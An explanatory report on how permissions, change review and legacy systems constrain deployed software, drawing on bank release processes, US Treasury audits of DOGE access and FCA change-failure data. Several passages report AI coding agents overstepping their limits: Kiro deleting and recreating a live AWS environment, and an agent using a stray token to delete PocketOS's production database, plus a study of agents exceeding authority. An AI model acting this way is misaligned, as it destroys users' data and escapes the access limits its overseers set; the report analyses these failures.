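# Access permissions, change control and legacy systems as limits on what software can do

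## What stands between finished code and a running system?

Access permissions, change control and legacy systems can keep finished software from running where it could have an effect. A programmer can write a better program for detecting fraud or balancing a power grid, but it goes unused until someone with the authority to deploy it does so. Before allowing that, banks, power companies and governments want to know who wrote the code, who checked it, who approved it and how they can undo the change if it fails. Some of their systems are also so old, or so cut off from outside networks, that even an approved program is hard to install.

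Engineers use *production* to mean the live systems that real customers, payments or machines depend on, as opposed to test copies. Starling Bank's *How we made everyone a Release Engineer* describes how the British bank keeps a simulated bank, DEMO, beside the real one, PROD. Starling feeds lifelike traffic into DEMO so that staff can break things there without customers noticing.

Getting anything into production takes both a credential and a privilege. A *credential* is whatever a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a smart card or a digital key. NIST's *credential*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects several official definitions, most of which describe an object that ties an identity to something its holder possesses and controls. A *privilege* is a right to do something otherwise off limits, and NIST's *privilege*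 adds that an authority defines such rights and sets them down in policy or rules. So a bank employee can log in with a valid credential and still lack the privilege to alter the payment system. Organisations are supposed to follow the rule of least privilege, which NIST's *least privilege* defines as giving each user, and each program acting for a user, the minimum that the assigned task needs.

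A *change* is any alteration to production, not just a new program. The European Union's detailed rules for financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (the EU resilience act), for example, cover changes to software, hardware, firmware and security settings. *Change control* is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, assess, approve, schedule and record changes. Each check in that procedure is a *gate*, whether it is a manager's signature or a two-second automated test.

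The system being changed can also be an obstacle. A *legacy system* is an old system still in use whose language, hardware or documentation makes it hard to change. US agencies define the term differently. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Information Technology* (2025), NASA weighs a system's importance, obsolescence, running costs and security, while the Defense Department counts a system as legacy when it plans to retire it within three years. The Defense Department's test would exclude a fifty-year-old system that nobody plans to replace, which is a reason to judge systems by how hard they are to change rather than by age. A common source of difficulty is COBOL, a business programming language that fewer and fewer people know how to maintain.

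An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that people move data across one by copying it to a USB stick or similar device and carrying it over by hand. Operators use air gaps to protect especially sensitive systems, including some of the *operational technology* (computers that run physical equipment such as turbines and pumps) in power plants and factories.

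### One small change at a large bank

Suppose a developer at a large bank has written a new rule that holds a payment and shows a warning when a customer sends an unusually large transfer to an account they have never paid before. The steps described here come from what real banks and technology companies have published about their own procedures, but no one company follows exactly this sequence.

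In *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, Monzo, another British bank, explains how it uses such rules. For each payment, the software picks the rules that apply, gathers the facts they need (such as the amount, or the number of transfers between the same two people in the past 24 hours) and runs them. It might then show a warning screen or open a fraud investigation, depending on the result. Each rule is a pure function, meaning that its output depends only on its inputs, so the developer can replay old payments through a new rule and see what it would have done.

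That replay matters because fraud is rare. At Monzo, about one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent. If the new rule caught every fraud and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest payments, then out of a million payments it would stop 100 frauds and hold up roughly 10,000 honest ones. The bank might not want such a rule even if its code had no bugs.

Suppose the numbers are better than that and the developer considers the rule finished. A colleague then reviews the change and can block it until the developer has dealt with any objections. A second reader can catch mistakes the developer missed, and the review also provides *separation of duties*, the rule that no one person can both make a change and approve it. Without that rule, a developer could quietly exempt their own account from the fraud checks. Banks differ a lot in how much they require beyond this. Monzo's *How we deploy to production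 over 100 times a day* (2022) describes a minimum of one review by an engineer on the team that owned the code, after which the developer could release it. Monzo called this "surprisingly light" for a bank.

Automated tests come next. They run the rule on prepared cases, such as a large transfer to a new payee or a payment with a missing field, and a failure blocks the change without human intervention. In effect, the engineers who wrote the tests can stop the change, and they often wrote them because something had gone wrong before. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Suhail Patel, who leads Monzo's platform group, said that when a bug causes an incident, the engineers immediately ask how to turn it into a check. The checks are mandatory, and anyone who wants to bypass one has to escalate to several people and justify the exception through a formal process.

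A security scan looks for a different kind of fault. The rule might flag all the right payments but still write account numbers to a log that too many employees can read, or depend on an open-source package with a known vulnerability. Capital One's *Focusing on the DevOps Pipeline* lists sixteen gates that the large US bank uses in designing its release process, including a vulnerability scan and a separate scan of open-source components. Security staff decide which findings are serious enough to block a release.

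Next, a person or a program fills in a *change ticket*, which records the purpose, scope and timing of the change, the results staff expect, and a plan for backing out. The EU rules require all of these, and whoever runs the change process can send back an incomplete ticket. If payments are failing at three in the morning, the ticket helps the engineer on duty find out what has changed since yesterday. Outsiders read these records too. In the United States, the NCUA (2024), which regulates credit unions, announced the release of a booklet that guides examiners of financial institutions in assessing change management. Capital One's sixteen gates include an "automated change order", so the paperwork need not take staff much time.

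Approval is where the procedure gets more political. Starling has three layers of it, over and above the colleague's review:

- The author of the change usually gives *commit approval*, after confirming in the simulated bank that the change works, breaks nothing else and does not depend on code still to come.
- Nominated experts give *technical approval* to the whole batch of changes since the last release. They look for conflicts between changes that were each fine on their own.
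- An engineering lead, a director or a top executive gives *business approval*, which mostly concerns whether this is a safe moment to release anything.

Other organisations send changes to a *change advisory board* (CAB), a committee outside the development team. The DORA research programme, Google's survey project on how software teams work, names lowering the risk of changes and satisfying regulators as two important goals of change approval. Approval can meet the second goal without the first, since an auditor may accept a signature even if no one caught a mistake.

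Even an approved change may have to wait for a *release window*, a period in which the bank allows changes. A fault does more damage on a busy shopping day than on a quiet Tuesday, and Starling's business approver can hold a release for that reason. But Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to releasing software in stages, says performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so defects in a release made at a quiet time may not show up until the next morning.

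The release usually happens in stages. Test systems never match production exactly, and tests do not cover every case, so engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version (the *canary*) and compare the results with the rest. If a faulty version fails 20 percent of requests and the bank releases it everywhere, 20 percent of all requests fail. If the faulty version receives only 5 percent of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. The messaging company Slack starts with workspaces that its own staff use, then moves to about 2 percent of production traffic, followed by 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.

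A canary release is of limited use for testing the payment rule. On a day with a million payments, a 2 percent canary covers 20,000 of them, and at Monzo's fraud rate about two of those would be fraudulent. The bank would see if the rule crashed or flagged far too many people, but two fraudulent payments are too few to show whether it catches fraud. Finding that out may take weeks of full operation.

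Engineers therefore keep watching after the release. Monzo records the inputs and outputs of each fraud rule every time it runs, and its alerts identify the change and the team responsible for a problem. To guard against a bug that sends every payment at the bank to a fraud investigation, Monzo can set a rate limit on each kind of action. Once a rule exceeds the limit, the software stops applying those actions and alerts an engineer. At this stage the on-duty engineer can stop the rule, and the software can also stop it without a human decision.

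If something goes wrong, the usual remedy is *rollback*, a return to the previous version, which is generally quicker than finding the fault and writing a fix. Monzo's *Argo Rollouts at scale* (2022) describes how the bank made automated rollback the default for all of its more than 2,100 services because it had relied too much on testing, alerts and human discipline. Rollback restores only the software, so it doesn't help a customer who has already missed a deadline because the rule made their house deposit arrive a day late.

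The developer may never have had permission to change production directly during these steps. The *deployment pipeline*, the software that carries a change from one step to the next, can hold that permission instead. At Monzo, it blocks any version that has not first run in the test environment. The pipeline's own credentials are therefore valuable, because anyone who obtained them might be able to skip most of the steps above.

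The payment rule is also an easy case, because it goes into a modern system built for frequent changes. If the rule needed new data from a forty-year-old COBOL ledger, the bank would first have to find someone who understood the ledger. If the system were air-gapped, someone would have to carry the file in by hand.

### Delay, filter or ceiling

*Software leverage* here means how much effect a given amount of programming skill can have in the world. Its limits matter more now that AI has made code faster to write. Patel said in 2026 that writing code was no longer the bottleneck at Monzo, because an engineer could generate 10 or 20 candidate versions within hours and pick the best, when a single version had once taken days. Preserving trust and compliance in a regulated business remained hard, according to Patel. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) likewise attributes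 much of the practical value of AI coding tools to what surrounds the model, including its permissions, the checks on its output and human approval.

One side argues that coding skill makes little difference where other people decide what runs. Better code passes more tests and scans, but it does not open the release window. The same director must still review the payment rule, and can approve only one version or none, even if there are twenty excellent ones.

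Others reply that gates only delay changes, and that institutions can alter the gates or people can get around them. Monzo and Starling are both regulated British banks, but by their own published accounts, one required a single colleague's review and the other required three further layers of approval. Regulation therefore leaves banks some choice over how many people must approve a change. Monzo also argued that heavy sign-off is self-defeating because engineers save up their changes and release them in large, risky batches. Programmers can automate some of the checking too. Patel described using the AI model Claude to write some of Monzo's automated checks, and each check that people trust leaves less for a human reviewer to do.

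A gate can limit changes in three different ways. A *delay* makes a change arrive later, so the payment rule goes live unchanged in three weeks instead of today. A *filter* keeps some changes from ever arriving. A *ceiling* prevents any code, however good, from getting further.

Whether better code helps at a gate depends on whether the gate is a delay, a filter or a ceiling. A pure delay holds up superb code as long as mediocre code, and then lets it run. With a filter, better code helps only if the filter selects for quality. Tests and scans do, so a better programmer gets more through. A director who dislikes bothering customers with another warning screen is selecting for something else, and cleaner code will not change the decision. At a ceiling, better code makes no difference. An isolated machine is a ceiling for as long as nobody will carry the file to it, and many other apparent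 ceilings also rest on a decision that somebody could reverse.

A delay can also have the same effect as a rejection. Monzo describes fraud as a game of whack-a-mole, in which the bank blocks one scam and the fraudsters move to the next. A rule that waits three weeks for approval may go live after the scam it was meant to catch has disappeared. The bank's records would show a successful change, but it would not have helped the customers who lost money during those three weeks.

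So far, this section has assumed a developer who asks for permission. An intruder with a stolen credential files no change ticket, so a director who can permanently block an honest developer's rule does nothing to slow the intruder. The obstacles are instead the credentials themselves, the limits on what each one allows, the air gap if there is one, and the monitoring that might detect the intrusion. Coding skill cannot make a manager approve a change, but it may help an intruder find a flaw in the software that checks permissions and so avoid needing approval. However, the intruder usually lacks the documentation, the test copy and the colleagues who remember how the old ledger works.

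## Who may touch a production system, and do the permissions hold?

An intruder who ignores change control still has to get past permissions, the credentials and privileges that a system demands. Employees face the same barrier, though most notice it only when they need something outside their usual work. Organisations publish little about their own permissions, but two audit offices described those of the US Treasury in unusual detail in 2026. The department's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which pays most of the federal government's bills, made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

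### From request to login

*Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, took five access controls from federal security guidance. Staff must pass the background checks their job requires, take the required training, sign an agreement to follow the rules, receive access only through the agency's own procedure, and lose it when they leave. At the Fiscal Service, the procedure for getting access begins with a service request ticket that names the system and the level of access. A supervisor approves the ticket, and an administrator then sets up the account.

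At each login the employee has to prove their identity with something they know (a password), something they have (a smart card or a phone) or something about their body (a fingerprint). Sensitive systems usually require two of these, so that a stolen password is not enough. The login establishes only whose account it is, and the software then looks up what that account may do.

Most organisations assign those rights to *roles*, such as "payments developer" or "database administrator", rather than to individuals. If a bank with 500 engineers and 200 distinct rights set them person by person, it would face 100,000 yes-or-no decisions and have to revisit some whenever anyone changed jobs. With a dozen roles, it makes 2,400 decisions about what each role includes and 500 about who holds which. But a role has to cover everything any of its holders might need, so almost everyone ends up with some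 rights they never use.

The principle of least privilege, by contrast, limits each person to the access their work requires. The most common distinction is between read-only accounts, which can view data, and read-and-write accounts, which can also add, modify or delete it. An engineer tracing a missing payment needs to see the payment records but not alter them. Keeping rights this narrow takes constant upkeep. Treasury OIG found that the Fiscal Service had no written procedure for modifying people's access to the database behind its main payment system, though an official said that staff generally understood how to do it.

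The most dangerous actions should require a second person, even when each account's permissions are correctly limited. Federal agencies that submit payments through the bureau's Secure Payment System must divide the work between two people. A data entry operator creates the payment schedule, a batch of payments that go out together, and a certifying officer examines and approves it. Someone who steals the operator's credentials can create a fraudulent payment but cannot certify it.

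The weak point in this arrangement is the administrator who assigns the roles. Administrators need enough access to create accounts, repair a corrupted database and restart a failed server, and that access often also lets them take both roles or change the payment data directly. Organisations therefore keep the passwords to these accounts in a *vault*, a program that encrypts them and releases one only to a named person with a stated reason. The better vaults log the person in without revealing the password, record the session and change the password afterwards, so that a stolen copy soon stops working.

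Some organisations go further and give nobody permanent administrator rights. An engineer requests them when there is a fault to fix, a colleague or an automated rule approves the request, and the rights expire after an hour or two. Someone who needs them for two hours a week would hold them for 104 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 1.2 percent, so a thief who took over the account at a random moment would probably not get administrator rights. Expiry does not prevent mistakes the engineer makes while holding full rights on the live system, though.

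Programs also need accounts, including deployment pipelines and the nightly jobs that back up databases. A program often proves its identity with a *token*, a long string of characters that works for whoever presents it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the types of token at Railway, a cloud hosting company. The broadest gives access to everything in a customer's account. Narrower ones give access to a single workspace or project, and an outside application can get just the permissions that a user has agreed to. Railway also issues short-lived tokens to AI tools that connect through a newer interface. Without an expiry date, a token that someone made for a script three years ago may still work long after everyone has forgotten it.

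These controls check who is acting and whether they have permission, but not whether the action is sensible. At Treasury OIG's request, the Fiscal Service searched two months of payments for impossible taxpayer numbers, such as nine identical digits. It found more than 560,000 such payments, worth about $23 billion. Most may well have been proper (98 percent came from the tax authority), but a payment can have a valid approval and still carry an impossible taxpayer number, just as code can run with valid permissions and still do something that isn't sensible.

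### Rights wider than the task

In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, use to track their spending stopped working in one region. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a February 2026 Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely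 foreseeable".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the fault had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and had prompted no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

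The two accounts disagree much more about what to blame than about what happened. In both, an engineer had too much access and an agent used it. Amazon is right that the role was too broad for anyone, and that a narrower one would have stopped Kiro just as it would have stopped a person. But a broad role may cause no harm for years if the engineer who holds it would never delete a live environment to fix a fault in it. An agent with the same role may choose that fix. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this helps less than it might because the person who answers the request can be the engineer who set the agent to work.

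Amazon then introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, which restores the check by a second person that was missing in December. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule referred to access for an agent.

A similar argument broke out within weeks over Amazon's retail website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four high-severity incidents on the site in a single week, and linked the trouble to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and blamed even that one on systems that had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted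 the reference before the meeting that discussed them. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the reference was deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

The case of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, is better documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, wrote about it. An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent, reportedly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working through the coding tool Cursor, was supposed to be working on a problem in a test environment. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the Railway storage volume that held PocketOS's live data.

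PocketOS had made that token for the routine task of adding and removing web domains. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, did not know that it could also delete production data and said that Railway had given no warning of this. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, largely concedes the point. The token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. A narrower token was available, but Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which to pick. Because the token was valid, Railway's software carried out the agent's request just as it would have carried out one from an ordinary script.

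Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and Tom's Hardware reproduces the founder's relieved message of 27 April. The mistake had become an emergency because Railway's 48-hour period for undoing a deletion covered only volumes deleted through its website. When a program sent the instruction directly, the deletion was immediate. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to both. A waiting period is a cruder protection than a token with narrow permissions, but it works without anyone having to foresee which token is too powerful.

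Kiro worked with rights that an engineer had lent it, while the PocketOS agent used rights that nobody had meant to give it, because it could reach the token. To know what an agent can do, an organisation therefore has to count every credential on the machine where the agent runs, as well as the rights it assigned on purpose. It also cannot rely on the agent to stay within its authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 test runs, which were designed with no access controls to stop them.

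### Stolen credentials

A thief with a working credential gets whatever rights its owner had. The best-known figures on how often this happens come from a yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, for the first time in the study's 19 years, stolen credentials were not the most common way in. Attackers got in by abusing credentials in 13 percent of breaches and by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*.

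Part of the drop occurred because Verizon added a category for attackers who talk their way in with an invented story, which took in some cases previously counted as credential abuse. Descope puts the share at 16 percent under the old categories, still about half the figure for software flaws. The 13 percent also counts only breaches that began with credential abuse. An intruder who entered through a flaw in a web server may then need somebody's login to reach the payment system, and credential abuse occurs at some stage in 39 percent of breaches, more than any other method of attack.

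SpyCloud, which tracks stolen credentials, emphasises a more alarming number from the same study: 73 percent of ransomware victims had a credential leak or an infection with data-stealing software in the year before the attack. This does not show how many of the attacks began with a leak, because leaks are very common. The median small organisation in the data had seven a year and the median larger one had 20, so many organisations that did not suffer a ransomware attack probably had leaks too.

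Verizon's data end before the surge in attacks of autumn 2026. As late as September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing a record number of security fixes, but no matching rise in attacks had yet appeared. That summer, AI models under security evaluation had reached real systems, mostly by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

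On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were finding familiar kinds of weakness faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply, but the agency saw no new kinds. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes. The attackers' tools were still easy to detect, and the agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

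That is encouraging about permissions as a method, but less encouraging about how organisations manage them. Least privilege and expiring access are old advice. Many organisations could neglect it with little harm when an attacker had to spend days looking for one stray token, but that search now takes little effort.

The starkest numbers come from Japan, where companies reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026, against fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the news site Nippon.com. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September, so the daily rate rose from about 10 to about 52. The count leaves out financial and telecoms firms, so the real total may be higher. But an attack on one cloud provider can lead many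 of its customers to file reports, so there may have been far fewer than 830 separate intrusions. The count also does not separate intruders who logged in with a stolen credential from those who broke in some other way.

### Orders from the top

The people who decide on access usually have a superior who can overrule them. On 20 January 2025 the US president signed an executive order that created the United States DOGE Service to carry out an efficiency programme, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The order required agency heads to give the service full and prompt access to all unclassified records, software and IT systems. This reversed least privilege, because agencies had to grant access first and then work out which tasks it was for.

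Treasury appointed two DOGE employees that week and assigned them to projects at the Fiscal Service. One project was to understand and improve how the bureau makes payments. The other was to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. The breadth of the order raised fears that the newcomers could alter or leak the data, and several groups sued. GAO later compared the access tickets, the accounts and the system logs to see what the two employees, whom it calls A and B, could really do. Its findings on this point are preliminary, and cover the period up to 11 April 2025. Employee B had accounts with these rights:

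| System | Purpose | Data | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment Automation Manager | Checks payments and groups them for disbursement | Read only | Could read a copy |
| Secure Payment System | Lets agencies create and certify payments | Read only, except for write access from 31 January to 1 February | Could read a copy |
| Central Accounting Reporting System | Produces payment reports | Read only, no personal data | No access |
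| Automated Standard Application for Payments | Lets recipients withdraw grants and other funds | No access | Could read a copy |

The bureau gave B the write access by mistake. The requester had changed the ticket several times, switching between "read-only" and "read/write", and a Treasury official said the administrator was confused about what the approved request meant. But the last level on the ticket before approval was "read/write", so the administrator may have just followed it. The bureau corrected the account the next day. B first logged in on 5 February, four days after the correction, and GAO found no evidence of changes to the data. B resigned on 6 February, and the bureau removed the access the same day.

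Employee A had no account on the payment systems but could ask bureau staff to open any of them and show particular data, which officials called "over the shoulder" access. The systems log the account in use and not who else is viewing the screen, so the bureau cannot give a full list of what A saw, and A's access was harder to track than that of the employee who had credentials.

The technical limits on B's account held once the bureau had set them correctly, but the checks on B were much weaker. The bureau issued B a laptop before B had agreed to its security rules, and it had fully carried out none of the five access controls that GAO examined. B then sent payment information to the DOGE team at another agency without encrypting it or getting approval, and the bureau's security tools did not block the message because nobody had configured them to. John Davisson, deputy director of the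 privacy group EPIC, sharply criticized Treasury in *Federal News Network* (2026), pointing out that it had concluded that one DOGE employee could cause "inestimable damage" and still had not obtained a signed agreement.

Treasury OIG audited the same bureau and called its controls "generally adequate", a surprisingly milder verdict than GAO's. The verdicts differ largely because the auditors focused on different people. The inspector general found that staff had followed the rules for granting and removing access for 19 of 20 users. It also described an employee who had skipped the normal onboarding process. It did not mention DOGE, but its dates for the mistaken write access match those of employee B, the one employee around whom GAO built its assessment. According to the two audits taken together, the procedure worked for nearly everyone who went through it but failed for someone who arrived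 on the authority of a presidential order.

The president and the Treasury secretary have the authority to decide who gets privileges on Treasury's systems, so one could argue that nobody overrode anything and the permissions worked as intended when B got access. That is a fair point about the technology, which works the same way whether an instruction from the right office is wise or reckless. But the bureau's rules for granting access also required a signed agreement. Senior officials could have changed that rule openly. Instead, the bureau gave B access without the signature.

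From 8 February 2025, a federal court order in a case brought by New York and other states kept the DOGE team out of Treasury's payment systems altogether. B had already left, so the order mainly affected A and the five people Treasury added to the team between February and April. On 11 April the court partly lifted the order, allowing access under specific conditions.

Much the same happened at the Social Security Administration, whose old code the DOGE team also planned to rewrite. In March 2025 Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, temporarily barred the agency from giving the team access to records that identified individuals. An injunction in April continued the restriction but made exceptions, including one for anonymised data. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended the injunction during the appeal, so the agency could again open its records to the team. The courts delayed access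 at both agencies by two to three months, and at Treasury they also attached conditions.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected earlier statements to the court and disclosed that members of the Social Security team had shared agency data through an outside server that the agency had not approved for that purpose. The agency could not determine exactly what they had shared. Read-only access protects a payment system against tampering, but it does little to keep personal information private, because anyone who can read and copy a record can also send it elsewhere.

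### Whom the permissions restrain

Permissions limit people who ask for access and accept the answer, as nearly all employees do nearly all of the time. Even a brilliant engineer cannot repair a payment with read-only rights to the payment records. Likewise, a program whose token covers a single project can act only on that project, however capable the AI model behind it, unless it can reach a wider token or exploit a flaw in the software that enforces the limit.

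Programming skill hardly mattered where permissions failed in these cases. The PocketOS agent deleted a company's database with one short command that a beginner could have sent. Employee B gained access to the payment systems through an appointment. The harm either could do depended on how broad their access rights were, and a better programmer with the same rights could have done little more damage to PocketOS than the agent did.

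Skill does matter to an intruder who has no credential and must find a flaw, and Verizon's figures suggest that this is now more common than getting in with a credential. If AI makes flaws easier to find, it will most help intruders, who do not ask a manager for access. But the British agency reports familiar weaknesses, which suggests that most attackers do not yet need much originality.

Narrow permissions are useful even against people who ignore the rules, because they limit what any one account can do after something has gone wrong. Once the bureau had corrected employee B's account, nobody using it in the ordinary way could have altered a payment, whether B, an AI agent acting for B or a thief with B's password. Any of them could still have copied the data, and the block on altering payments would have lasted only until someone with the authority to lift it approved another ticket.

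## Does change review stop bad changes, or only slow all changes down?

An engineer with permission to change a payment system can still make a change that breaks it. Change review is supposed to prevent that. Few engineers object to a colleague reading their code. The dispute is about approval from outside the team, especially by a change advisory board (CAB), which critics believe delays changes without filtering out the bad ones.

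### Four kinds of change

Large organisations rarely put every change through the same review. Many sort changes with categories from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, studied how this works in practice. The glossary of the FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) distinguishes four kinds:

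- A *standard change* is low-risk, fairly common and follows a written procedure, so the organisation authorises it in advance. Renewing a security certificate that expires every year would usually count.
- A *normal change* has to go through the complete change process. At most banks, the payment-warning rule described earlier would be one.
- A *major change* is high in risk or impact, such as moving customers' accounts to a new ledger. It usually needs approval from management and a CAB.
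- An *emergency change* has to go in as soon as possible, for example to end an outage or close a security hole, and follows a shortened procedure.

A change's category can affect how quickly it goes live more than anything in its code. The same ten lines might go live this afternoon as a standard change or wait two weeks for a meeting as a major one. The person who wants the change often proposes its category, so somebody has to check that people aren't labeling changes "standard" or "emergency" to skip the queue.

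A CAB typically brings together people from operations, security and the business departments that would suffer if a change failed. They read the change tickets, question the people who wrote them about testing and rollback, and then approve each change, reject it, send it back for more work or move it to another date. The FCA defines the board's job as helping with the "assessment, prioritisation, authorisation and scheduling of changes", so refusing permission is only part of the job. Like Starling's technical approvers, a board can also spot clashes between changes that are each sound on their own. For example, one team might plan to restart a database on Saturday night while another plans to move a million records into it at the same hour.

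### What the rules require

Banks and power companies have change advisory boards (CABs), but none of four important sets of rules that cover them makes a CAB compulsory by name. Only the European Union's rules expressly require independent approval.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the managers of listed companies to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Act has no rule about software changes, but programs calculate most of the figures in the accounts. If a developer could quietly alter how a billing program records revenue, the accounts could be wrong however careful the accountants were. Auditors therefore pick a sample of changes to financial programs and ask for evidence that someone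 authorised and tested each one, and that the developer could not put it live alone. The company can choose how to provide this evidence, such as through a colleague's recorded approval or a committee's minutes, but it has to persuade its auditor that the method is adequate.

The EU resilience act is stricter. *Article 9.4(e)*, reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems. The EU's detailed rules add that the functions that approve changes must be independent of those that request and implement them. This is to ensure objectivity and avoid conflicts of interest, according to the recital in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024).

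The word "functions" could be a problem for banks that rely on peer review. A colleague at the next desk is a different person from the author but arguably belongs to the same function, so a review that satisfies an American auditor might not satisfy a European supervisor. The rules don't specify what form the independent approver must take, so it could be a committee or a single manager in another department. Springlex's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024) shows that certain firms, mostly small, which follow a simplified regime, must also approve every change, but the approver need not be independent. In an emergency, the full rules let a firm make a change first, as long as it documents, reassesses and approves the change afterwards.

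US federal agencies follow a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its control on configuration changes, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces, requires an agency to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types, and approve or reject it after considering the effects on security and privacy. The agency must also keep records and name a body that convenes to oversee the process. That comes close to requiring a committee, but the agency decides what the body is and when it meets. The official commentary on STIGViewer mentions change advisory boards only as an example. The control applies to systems in the catalogue's moderate and high security categories, not the lowest.

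The grid rules are even less specific about who approves changes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the companies that run the high-voltage network. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved a new version of NERC's standard on changes, *CIP-010-5*, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and it takes effect in 2028. *CIP-010-5* requires a company to authorise any change that alters how security controls behave on its more important systems, but does not specify who must authorise it. The company can even authorise a program to make changes by itself.

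NERC is much stricter about testing. For the systems with the highest impact on the grid, a company must test each change first, usually on a copy, and record how the copy differs from the live system and how it allowed for the differences. After the change, it must check that the security controls still work. At least every 35 days, it must also look for unauthorised changes to the highest-impact systems. This is one of the few parts of change control that covers people who never ask for permission, although an intruder could do a lot in 35 days. The standard exempts equipment that cannot support this monitoring. FERC worried that companies would exempt themselves without oversight, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for the exemption and make companies report each use of it.

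So a firm that sends every change to a weekly committee has mostly chosen to do so itself. That choice may be reasonable, because meeting minutes are easy to show to an auditor, and a manager who has them after an outage is in a better position than one who has to explain why a committee seemed unnecessary.

### A million changes at financial firms

The FCA has some of the best data on whether change review works. It asked 23 financial firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers) for figures on the changes they made in 2019 and the incidents that resulted. Four more firms provided their complete logs. The FCA also sent questionnaires to board members and held workshops. It then scored each firm on how often its changes caused incidents, how severe those incidents were, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed, and looked for traits that the better firms shared.

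The firms made over 1 million changes that year, and on average 1.6 percent of them caused an incident. For major changes the rate was 3.8 percent, or 2,600 incidents from nearly 68,000 changes. For emergency changes it was 1.5 percent, which would be about 500 incidents from just over 33,000 changes. In all, the FCA counted 13,767 incidents from changes, and 14 percent of those incidents affected customers.

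Those totals do not quite fit together. If 13,767 incidents were 1.6 percent of all changes, there would have been about 860,000 changes, not over a million. With a million changes, the rate would be 1.4 percent, or almost 2 percent using the "nearly 20,000" incidents mentioned in an annex to the review. The FCA does not explain the differences, but the 1.6 percent may be an average of the firms' own rates. If one firm makes 100,000 changes and 1 percent fail, and another makes 10,000 and 3 percent fail, the average of the two rates is 2 percent, but only 1.2 percent of all their changes failed. The incident counts may also cover a different set of firms from the change count. On any of these figures, between one change in 50 and one in 70 went wrong. The figures for major changes are consistent with each other.

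Fewer than 2 percent of changes failed, but changes caused 7.4 percent of the incidents that customers noticed and 24 percent of those that firms classed as highly severe. Major changes made up about 7 percent of all changes but caused 19 percent of the incidents from changes. Workshop participants attributed this to complexity and to the difficulty of breaking a major change into smaller pieces.

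The low rate for emergency changes is the most surprising number, because these changes get the least scrutiny beforehand. But it is only weak evidence that scrutiny is unnecessary. An emergency change often goes in while an incident is already open, and the FCA points out that staff may then not record further trouble as a new incident. The FCA also suggests that people take more care when they know the risk is high. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5 percent of all changes, but almost 20 percent at some firms. Firms with more legacy technology tended to make more emergency changes, and more of those changes failed.

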